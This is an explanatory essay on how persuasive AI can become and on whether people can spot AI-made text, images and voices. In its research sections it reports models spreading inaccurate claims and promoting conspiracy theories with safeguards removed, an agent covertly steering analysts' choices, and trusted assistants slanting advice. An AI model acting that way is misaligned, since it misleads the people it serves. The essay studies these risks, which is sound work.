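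Suppose one senator sits on the banking committee and wants agriculture, a second sits on agriculture and wants armed services, and a third sits on armed services and wants banking. No two of them can make a swap that pleases both, but a three-way exchange gives all three what they want. Only someone who knows what each of them wants will see it. There are 323,400 possible three-way exchanges among 100 people, and about 332 million among 1,000. Johnson could search a small part of the 323,400 in his head. An AI with information about what thousands of people want could search far more, and could often solve a person's problem itself instead of finding someone else to do it.

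This kind of persuasion can be dangerous even though every deal is fair. Each person gains from dealing with the AI, but they may all regret how powerful it becomes. Anyone who refuses gives up those gains and does almost nothing to limit the AI's power. Competing AIs would have to offer people better terms, which might keep any one AI from gaining too much. Binder doubts the competition would stay even, since an AI with a small lead could find better trades and use the gains to extend its lead.

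The lower bound holds only for actions that people have some reason to take. It doesn't measure how easily an AI could persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings or a democrat to support a dictator. Johnson also already had something to trade, because his position put him at the centre of the Senate. An AI without access to people's wishes and resources would have little to offer. If the argument is right, it also counts against Altman's ordering. Finding good deals among thousands of people takes knowledge, planning and judgement, so this route to superhuman persuasion becomes available only as general intelligence improves.

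### Vigilant listeners and rival persuaders

The measured gains from scale are one sign of a ceiling on persuasion. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points, so at that rate a model that moves people by 12 points would need about 35 million times as much computation to move them by 24. Post-training has produced faster gains, but nobody knows how long they can continue, and the 100-point scale limits their total.

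The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a deeper reason to expect limits, arguing in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most accounts of propaganda assume. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, liars would have exploited them until listening to anyone did more harm than good. Humans instead evolved what Mercier calls "open vigilance". We compare a claim with what we already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and has a motive to mislead us. People who are too tired or confused to do this tend to reject new claims, so wearing people down should make them harder to persuade.

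Barnes made a similar evolutionary argument and added a historical one. From the 1950s the CIA looked for mind control methods in its MKUltra programme and had little success, though Barnes had the impression that the programme was not very well run.

Mercier's account is a good argument against cognitive exploits but a weaker one against a persuader with a good record. Suppose you have checked 200 of an assistant's answers, on tax forms, recipes and train times, and 199 were right. It would be sensible to trust the next one. If that answer is about a candidate for the county council, and the company has told the assistant to favour one side, you will have accepted slanted advice even though your vigilance worked as it should. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes this kind of persuasion, in which trusting the AI is nearly always in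 a person's interest and the exceptions are hard to notice. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people trusted Claude less after they recognised a wrong answer, but a voter may never find out that advice about a council race was slanted.

Competition from rival persuaders may limit AI's influence more than listeners' own resistance does. If both sides of a campaign have equally good chatbots and voters talk to both, doubling the persuasiveness of each changes little. Kokotajlo expected uneven access, which would give the better-equipped side an advantage. Rivals also can't correct a message if they never reach the audience. Barnes feared that people afraid of manipulation would let themselves and their children hear only AIs that shared their ideology.

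### The limit in Bayesian persuasion

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow derived an exact limit for one kind of persuader in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their persuader cannot lie but can choose what evidence to gather, and the listener is Bayesian, so she revises her beliefs as the laws of probability require. Linch lists such selective investigation among the methods an AI could use.

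In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. With no evidence she convicts nobody, and with a perfect investigation she convicts the 30% who are guilty.

The prosecutor can do better by choosing an imperfect investigation. It must incriminate every guilty defendant and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

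| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She hears only true results and interprets each correctly, yet the evidence doesn't reduce the number of mistakes she makes. She wrongly convicts 30 people, and she would have made the same number of mistakes by acquitting everyone.

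No honest investigation can produce more than 60 convictions. An investigation does not change how many defendants are guilty, so the judge's belief must still average 30% over all 100 cases. If she convicts a share *q* of them, and believes in guilt at 50% or more in each of those, then 0.5 × *q* cannot exceed 0.3, and *q* cannot exceed 0.6. In general, when the listener's initial belief is below what she needs to act,

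highest possible share persuaded = initial belief ÷ belief needed to act

If the standard were 90% instead of 50%, the prosecutor could win at most 33 convictions. Gathering evidence in ten rounds instead of one would not help, because the average belief in guilt must stay at 30% throughout. So a persuader cannot exceed the limit by moving a perfectly rational listener in many small steps.

The limit is the same for a human and an AI, however intelligent the AI is. But 60 convictions is twice as many as there would be if the truth were known, and human persuaders may be far below that limit. The theory therefore leaves an AI some room to do better than they do, even if all its assumptions hold. Several of those assumptions also might not apply to an AI.

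The judge knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation. If she wrongly believed that the investigation never incriminated the innocent, the prosecutor could choose one that incriminates everybody and win 100 convictions. Someone who reads thirty true facts from a chatbot may be in much the same position, because they don't know how many facts on the other side it left out. Labels and warnings about a persuader's motives did little to protect book shoppers or people who saw political advertisements matched to their personality. Real listeners seem to discount a biased source much less than a Bayesian would, even when told about its motives.

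The judge's standard for conviction is also fixed in the model. A persuader who made her angry enough about crime to convict at a 40% probability of guilt could win 75 convictions without changing her beliefs about the evidence. Binder's deals also fall outside the model, because they change what the listener gains by agreeing.

Competition between persuaders can limit their influence. If a defence lawyer could order a perfect test for each of the 60 people with incriminating results, the judge would convict only the 30 who are guilty. Simple cases like this support the hope that rival AIs would bring people closer to the truth, provided that they hear from both and somebody has a reason to look for the missing evidence.

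### What evidence would favour each side

Repeating the 2026 contest, in which AI slowed to human speed only tied with the debaters, would be an inexpensive and informative test. If new models began to win clearly at that speed, they would be choosing better arguments, which would suggest that AI can become more persuasive than the best humans. If several more generations only tied while improving quickly at mathematics and programming, that would suggest a limit to persuasion near the level of the best humans. Researchers, and companies that set thresholds for manipulation in their safety policies, would need to find the instructions that make each new model most persuasive.

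Researchers could test the argument that competition between AIs protects people from persuasion by having each participant talk to a strong model on one side of an issue and a weaker or older one on the other. If opinions hardly changed, competition would be a real protection even between unequal models. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if the stronger model won most people over.

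No reported experiment has run long enough to show how much an AI can persuade people over a long relationship. A suitable experiment would have to follow people who had chosen an assistant or companion and come to rely on it, and compare those whose AI leaned one way on some issue with those whose AI did not. Mercier's account predicts small effects on subjects where people can check what they hear, and allows for larger ones where they can't. If effects kept growing over a year on subjects that people know well, that would be strong evidence against his account.

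The earliest sign of superhuman persuasion may appear in the job market. Linch observes that people in persuasion-heavy industries use AI about as much as other office workers, whereas software engineers, whose work AI does well, use it much more. Companies have a strong incentive to replace their salespeople with AI if it sells better. If they hand AI their most valuable negotiations, and not just routine emails, they will have found a persuasive skill that fifteen-minute conversations with strangers do not measure.

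## Whether AI gets better at informing as it gets better at persuading

Forecasts of superhuman persuasion don't settle whether the same models will also make people better informed. Print and radio became more reliable only when the people involved did, but language models can themselves improve in epistemic capability, the skill of finding and explaining what is true, from one generation to the next. If true arguments also persuaded better than false ones, more persuasive AI would be good for public knowledge.

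### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The most hopeful evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a version of GPT-4 responded to their reasons in a short conversation. Their belief in the theory fell substantially, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought that evidence would not change such beliefs, because people hold them out of distrust or group loyalty.

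In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants in their first experiment rated their belief at about 82 out of 100 beforehand.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
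| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. The AI without evidence still told people that their theory was false, so that claim alone had little effect. Trust in AI increased the effect somewhat, but belief still fell by about 11 points among people with low trust.

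In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed it with GPT-5.2, by 11.8 among those who received a single tailored message, and by 1.4 among those who discussed an unrelated topic. GPT-5.2's effect was 0.88 standard deviations, between the 0.79 and 1.15 of the two original experiments. The samples differed, so this comparison is rough, but it shows no obvious improvement in debunking with newer models.

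Debunking is harder just after an event, when few facts are available and rumours are still forming. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) nevertheless reports that it worked soon after two crises. It is less clear whether it made people more sceptical in general. In one experiment, people who had discussed conspiracy theories about Charlie Kirk were no less drawn to conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular theories fell by 3.3 points, but the drop was barely significant, and was not significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the follow-up survey.

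### Promoting the theories instead

These experiments had the AI argue for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it, with permission to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

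| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it was on average no more persuasive when debunking conspiracy theories than when promoting them. People rated the AI that promoted them as more informative and its arguments as stronger. This may be partly because it agreed with something they already half believed.

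The truth did have an advantage in some other respects. With the safeguards removed, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Debunking also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promotion had little effect on them. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But that correction came immediately, from researchers who knew which claims were false, and someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually have no such help.

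The last row of the table is the most useful result because only the instructions changed, not the model. GPT-4o could already tell true claims from false ones well enough to avoid most of the false ones, but it did so only when told to. The remaining rise of 4.6 points shows that mostly accurate claims can still make a false theory more believable.

GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. In this case a newer generation did give truth an advantage over falsehood, presumably because of how OpenAI trained it and not because it knew more. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can still use an older model or one without safeguards.

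### When persuading better meant being less accurate

The evidence is less encouraging for political arguments, which are a more common use of persuasion than conspiracy theories. In their 2025 experiments on what makes AI persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and they counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% were accurate by that measure, but the instruction that increased persuasion the most, to use facts and evidence, made the most persuasive models less accurate.

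| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Post-training involved a similar tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy. The later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the earlier one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies with a reward model made open models more persuasive but lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points. Training them to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not clearly make them more persuasive.

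Newer models were not reliably more accurate either. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier. All the models were writing arguments meant to persuade, so this shows that a more capable model can be less accurate when arguing a case, not that GPT-4.5 had less knowledge.

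The percentage of claims that are accurate also doesn't show how many claims people hear. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Listeners, who don't know which claims are accurate, would hear about three times as many accurate claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

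False claims do not seem to explain why these models were persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by about two thirds. The difference in topics probably explains this. Someone arguing for or against a higher pension age has plenty of true facts to choose from, so inventing false ones adds little. Few true facts support the theory that the government controls people through aircraft trails, so a model that isn't allowed to invent any has a much weaker case. If so, an accuracy rule would protect people well against plain falsehoods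 but poorly against one-sided political arguments.

### Why listeners reward the number of claims

Persuaders have less reason to be accurate if people don't notice false claims or don't hold them against the speaker. In the 2026 contests between AI and experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people mostly didn't notice. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and were associated with about as much persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

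A listener who cannot check claims can only respond to how many there are and how plausible they sound. Suppose a persuader has used up ten solid facts and could add ten doubtful ones, half of them false. Each claim the listener accepts adds 0.3 points of persuasion, roughly the figure from the 2025 experiments, and each false claim the listener catches costs 1 point. If listeners catch a share *p* of the false claims, the ten extra claims add

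5 × 0.3 + 5 × [(1 − *p*) × 0.3 − *p*] = 3 − 6.5*p*

points. The persuader gains unless listeners catch at least 46% of the falsehoods. The cost of 1 point is invented, but the reasoning would hold for other values. A company that trained a model only on how far opinions moved would be rewarding it for adding doubtful claims, even if nobody at the company wanted it to mislead people.

Some evidence suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The conspiracy debunker with shorter replies made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and its effect was no smaller. This is weak evidence, because at 0.3 points per claim the expected loss was only about 2.6 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7. The model that had to use accurate arguments provides better evidence. Averaged over both directions, it made 12.0 relevant, checkable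 claims per conversation, against 12.6 for the standard model, yet it promoted conspiracy theories far less effectively. People apparently respond to how strong the evidence is, even when they cannot tell whether it is true.

Accuracy also varied widely between the models in the 2026 contests, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. The trade-off is therefore a tendency that developers can work against. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whether AI advocacy leaves voters better informed also depends on what it replaces, because much human campaigning is selective or misleading too.

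### Checking by machine

If listeners cannot check claims themselves, another AI might do it for them. Machine fact-checking already works well enough for research. In the 2025 experiments, the fact-checking model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional human fact-checkers. The model checked 466,769 claims, which would take one person about 40 working years at ten minutes a claim.

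A fact-checker that is usually right can still give many mistaken warnings. If a chatbot makes 37 claims in a conversation and a fifth of them are false, a checker that is wrong about one claim in ten would flag about 6.7 of the 7.4 false claims and 3 of the 29.6 true ones. About three in ten of its warnings would then be mistaken. Checking claims one by one would also fail to reveal that a chatbot had given thirty true facts that all support one side.

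Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, separates writing a note from approving it. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In 2025 it began letting AI write notes but left the rating to people. AI can supply far more notes than volunteers could, and a biased note still needs approval from people on both sides. But raters might find a false note helpful, since the experiments with debaters and canvassers suggest that people are poor at recognising false claims that sound informative.

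Mathematics has a much stronger kind of check. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, on which many other results depended. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader needs to trust the small program that applies those rules and confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one, but does not need to trust OpenAI or its model.

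Few public disputes can be settled like this. If the dispute is over whether Britain should raise its state pension age, a computer can check the arithmetic of a cost estimate, but the estimate depends on how long people will live and how many will keep working, which somebody has to measure or guess. Nobody can prove from axioms whether a bricklayer with a bad back should wait as long as an accountant. People who accepted every number could still disagree about raising the age, so even perfect fact-checking would leave room for persuasion.

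### Experts and judgement calls

People might expect expertise to protect them when automated checks can't settle a decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) described an experiment on such decisions, reported in full in Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory programme.

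The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. According to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it also had instructions never to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

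The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations from the agent's leanings alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

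Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and analysts with no stake in an imaginary cooperative may have seen no reason to argue. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But individually harmless choices can add up to a problem. If 100 independent teams would have split evenly between two methods, but all used a model with the same leaning, about 86 would choose the same one. A minister reading their reports would mistake this for strong agreement among experts, when most of it came from one model.

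The agent seems to have improved the parts of the work that have right and wrong answers. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so the true benefit may be smaller. Still, the tool probably both made the analysts more accurate and made many of their judgement calls for them. The researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own.

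### Who can secure accuracy

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that responsibility for checking AI currently falls almost entirely on users, who have almost none of the tools they need. It adds that long use of AI weakens the skills that checking requires. Requarth reports in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (2026) that warnings about bias do not make up for this.

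Companies cannot rely on users' ratings to identify the problem. Anthropic and other researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it had distorted a user's picture of reality, and found them in about 1 in 1,300, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the people affected by harmful conversations in this study at first rated them positively. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would encourage more such conversations.

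The job of keeping persuasive models accurate falls mainly to the people who build them and those who write their instructions. They can measure accuracy and reward it in training alongside their other goals. They can also tell a model to use only accurate arguments, which worked well on GPT-4o. Developers can do this even when users wouldn't notice the difference, but they have to want to, and it may make their models somewhat less persuasive. A company that sells persuasion should not be the only judge of its own model's claims. Outside researchers can run the same automated checks if they can see the conversations.

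None of this restrains a campaign that runs its own open model with its own instructions. A listener's best protection against such a campaign may be a separate AI that checks its claims as they arrive and looks for facts the campaign left out. The listener would have to trust the checker, but could test it beforehand on questions with known answers, which isn't possible with a stranger's chatbot in the middle of an argument.

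## Why signs of AI-made text, images and voices stop working

Checking a chatbot's claims takes time, so people often start with the easier question of whether a machine made what they are seeing or hearing. They look for detection cues, which are visible or audible signs of AI, such as a hand with six fingers or an essay that keeps using the word "delve". Knowing that AI wrote an argument may not make it less persuasive, but when a caller sounds like your daughter, it matters a great deal whether the voice is really hers.

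A detection cue can expire in three ways:

1. The next model stops making the error.
2. Users hear about the sign and edit it out.
3. People pick up the habit themselves, so the sign starts to flag humans.

In the adaptation-lag formula, people who learn a cue close part of the lag, and the cue's expiry opens that part again.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. At first, a new sign appears in 95 of the AI essays and in 45 (5%) of the 900 human ones. Of the 140 essays with the sign, 95 are by AI, so an essay with the sign is 68% likely to be AI-made. Later, the sign appears in only 60% of AI essays and in 40% of human ones. The table also shows each change separately.

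| State of the cue | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Fewer AI essays have the sign | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| More human essays have the sign | 95 | 360 | 21% |
| Both changes | 60 | 360 | 14% |

An essay picked blindly has a 10% chance of being AI-made, so the expired cue is barely better than no cue. Even the new cue is wrong about a third of the essays it flags, because human essays outnumber AI ones nine to one. In general, if a share *b* of items is AI-made, and the sign appears in a share *h* of AI items and *f* of human items, then

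chance that a flagged item is AI-made = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In this example, far more damage is done when people pick up the habit than when AI text loses it, because honest writers get accused of using AI. When better models and careful users remove the habit from AI text, the main effect is that AI essays go undetected.

Most of the experiments below showed people about as many real items as fake ones, so guessing would score 50%. Where fakes are rare, someone who scored 60% or 70% on such a test would be wrong about most of the items they called fake.

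### From missing blinks to flawless skin

Early software for faking face videos learned from photographs, and few photographs online show people with their eyes closed. *In Ictu Oculi* (2018) proposed detecting fakes by their lack of blinking. Within two years this sign had weakened. In the videos that *Detecting Deepfake Videos* (2020) examined, fake faces blinked 2.2 times in ten seconds and real ones 4.8 times. A program that counted blinks could still use the difference, but a viewer who had learned that fakes never blink would have been fooled.

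Malformed hands were the best-known sign of an AI-made image in 2022 and early 2023, when generators often drew six fingers or fused two together. Newer versions soon made these mistakes much less often.

People had trouble with still portraits even earlier. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a study by Nightingale and Farid (2022) that tested faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. People could not reliably tell these faces from photographs and rated them as more trustworthy than real ones.

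In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded which flaws appeared in 100 images from each of five generators. They then asked 524 people to tell each generator's images from real photographs. The table covers four of the generators. Its last row gives the share of single images that people judged correctly before any training.

| | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
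|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings that don't match | over 50% | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Lopsided glasses | over 50% | over 50% | none | none |
| Malformed teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Overly perfect, idealised look | none | none | over 50% | over 50% |
| Judged correctly | 57% | 65% | 89% | 78% |

(The figures for earrings and glasses count only the images that contained them.)

GPT-5 had lost all three of the old flaws and Stable Diffusion 3.5 had lost two, but both had gained a polish that untrained people noticed. So output from a newer model is not always harder to detect. The polish may not last, though, because developers can change a model's style in the next round of post-training, and users can ask for a badly lit snapshot.

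Guo and colleagues also showed that learning the wrong cues can make people worse at spotting AI-made images. Some participants had a general lesson on flaws across all five generators, while others had a lesson on the one generator they would be tested on. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson lowered accuracy on single images from 88% to 81%, and the specific lesson raised it from 89% to 97%. With GPT-5, the general lesson made no real difference, and the specific one raised accuracy from 82% to 94%. Most public advice mixes old and new generators, so it may do little good or even some harm.

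Accuracy in other recent tests of still images ranges from near chance to quite good. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged Midjourney images chosen to be difficult and were right 54% of the time. Kim and Kim's 1,664 participants correctly judged 85% of portraits from ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 and a collection of real photographs. The choice of images probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. People who said they relied on skin texture or a painting-like look did somewhat better in Kim and Kim's test, so the portraits still had a recognisable style. Accuracy also fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones, or 24 points between ages 25 and 65.

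People do only somewhat better than chance at telling AI-made video from real video. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans watched silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and judged 62.5% correctly. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people scored 60% on clips from Veo 3 and two other generators. All of these generators date from 2025 or earlier, so even the latest results may not hold for the generators of late 2026.

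### "Delve", the em dash and other habits of text

Some cues for AI text never worked. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found readers could not reliably tell AI text from human text and relied on flawed intuitions, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. Pronouns are a poor cue because a model trained on millions of personal stories can easily write in the first person.

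Word counts gave better evidence. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, words it favoured spread quickly through academic writing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that their use often grew by more than 3,000% in scientific and technical fields. The most famous was "delve". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists posts by researchers that drew attention to it between 30 March and 1 April 2024.

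Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted online from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became less frequent from April 2024, almost as soon as people started pointing them out. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracted less attention, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using AI but had started removing the words that might give them away. The timing supports their explanation of how the decline began, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o, the model other researchers had credited, until May. Newer models may have contributed to the decline later.

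Volunteer editors at Wikipedia keep a public list of signs of AI writing to help each other spot it. Anyone can paste such a list into a chatbot and tell it to avoid the signs on it, though this does not always work. When Geng and Trotta told a small version of GPT-4o to avoid four telltale words, it used them less but did not stop.

The em dash, a long dash that many people regard as a sure sign of ChatGPT, may be becoming unreliable in all three ways at once. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays and counted the em dashes.

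| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to write plain prose without formatting | 0.2 |
| Two Llama models | 0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.2 on average, from 0.3 to 17.1 |

The sample is small, but em dash use fell sharply from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 used fewer em dashes than the average human essayist, so a reader who treated them as a sign of AI would be more likely to suspect the human. A Claude user could remove nearly all of them with one sentence of instructions, but GPT-4.1 still produced almost four per 1,000 words in a second test that explicitly banned them.

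The em dash has become more common in documents that people publish under their own names. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) found that the share of discussion sections in medical preprints with at least one em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT to 11.58% afterwards. Even if AI caused the whole increase, more than a third of the later sections with an em dash (4.23 ÷ 11.58) would have had one anyway. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the frequency of em dashes in press releases from the US Congress more than doubled in 2025, even among the same authors.

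Neither study can show how much of the rise comes from people using AI and how much from people who have read a lot of AI text and begun to write like it. Human imitation is therefore the hardest of the three routes to demonstrate. A reader judging a single press release has the same problem, because an author who starts using more dashes may have used a chatbot or picked up the habit from colleagues who use one.

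### Voices

Older speech software was easy to recognize by its flat, mechanical delivery. Cloning services can now copy a particular person's voice from a short recording. In January 2024 a political consultant used a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice, in audio that cost $150, to call thousands of voters and tell them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the service behind the Biden call. When 300 listeners labeled single clips as real or AI-generated, they correctly labeled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Another 304 people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time.

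Three earlier studies, which used less advanced clones, had put accuracy between 70% and 80%. The drop is consistent with better clones leaving fewer cues, but differences in speakers and recordings could also explain it. Listeners in the 2025 study did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, so people may do somewhat better on a real phone call, unless the caller makes them panic.

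*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a later paper also from 2025, found that in some conditions listeners could not tell clones from recordings at all, and that they consistently tended to label clones as human. In 2026, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reported that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Being good at spotting fake faces doesn't seem to help with voices either, according to *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Someone who gets a frightening call from a relative would do better to hang up and call the relative back than to listen for flaws.

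### The costs of relying on an old cue

The most obvious harm is false accusation. A teacher with 100 essays, ten of them by AI, who relied on the outdated cue from the worked example would accuse 42 students, 36 of them wrongly. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was cleared of misconduct.

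A person with an outdated cue may also feel more certain than someone with none. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked four people who rarely or never wrote with AI to judge 60 articles. The participants flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and assumed that humans write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true.

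In a study of video by Xue and colleagues, people on average expected to score 62% and scored 62.5%, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high against other Americans. Those who were too sure of individual judgements were also more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that overconfident viewers could help fakes spread. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident, so a little knowledge of AI may add to overconfidence.

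Suspicion can also lead people to dismiss real evidence. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people judging everyday images caught 58% of the AI-made ones but also rejected 20% of the real ones. If one image in ten were AI-made, they would reject 58 fakes and 180 real images out of every 1,000, so about three quarters of the images they rejected would be real. An earlier study, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), found that people recognised only 66.9% of real photographs as real. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers often mistook nature footage for AI.

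Politicians can exploit this doubt. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI. Anyone caught on camera can now claim that the footage is fake, and the claim becomes more plausible as AI fakes improve.

People also can't simply ignore whatever looks suspicious. After a small earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). If the damage had been real and the company had dismissed the picture as fake, the consequences could have been much worse than delays.

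### People who stay accurate

Some people are very good at detecting AI-made text, which is the best argument against giving up on detection. Russell and colleagues also recruited five people who often used AI for writing or editing. Without training or feedback, they read 300 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Paraphrasing the AI articles or rewriting them to sound more human did not fool them.

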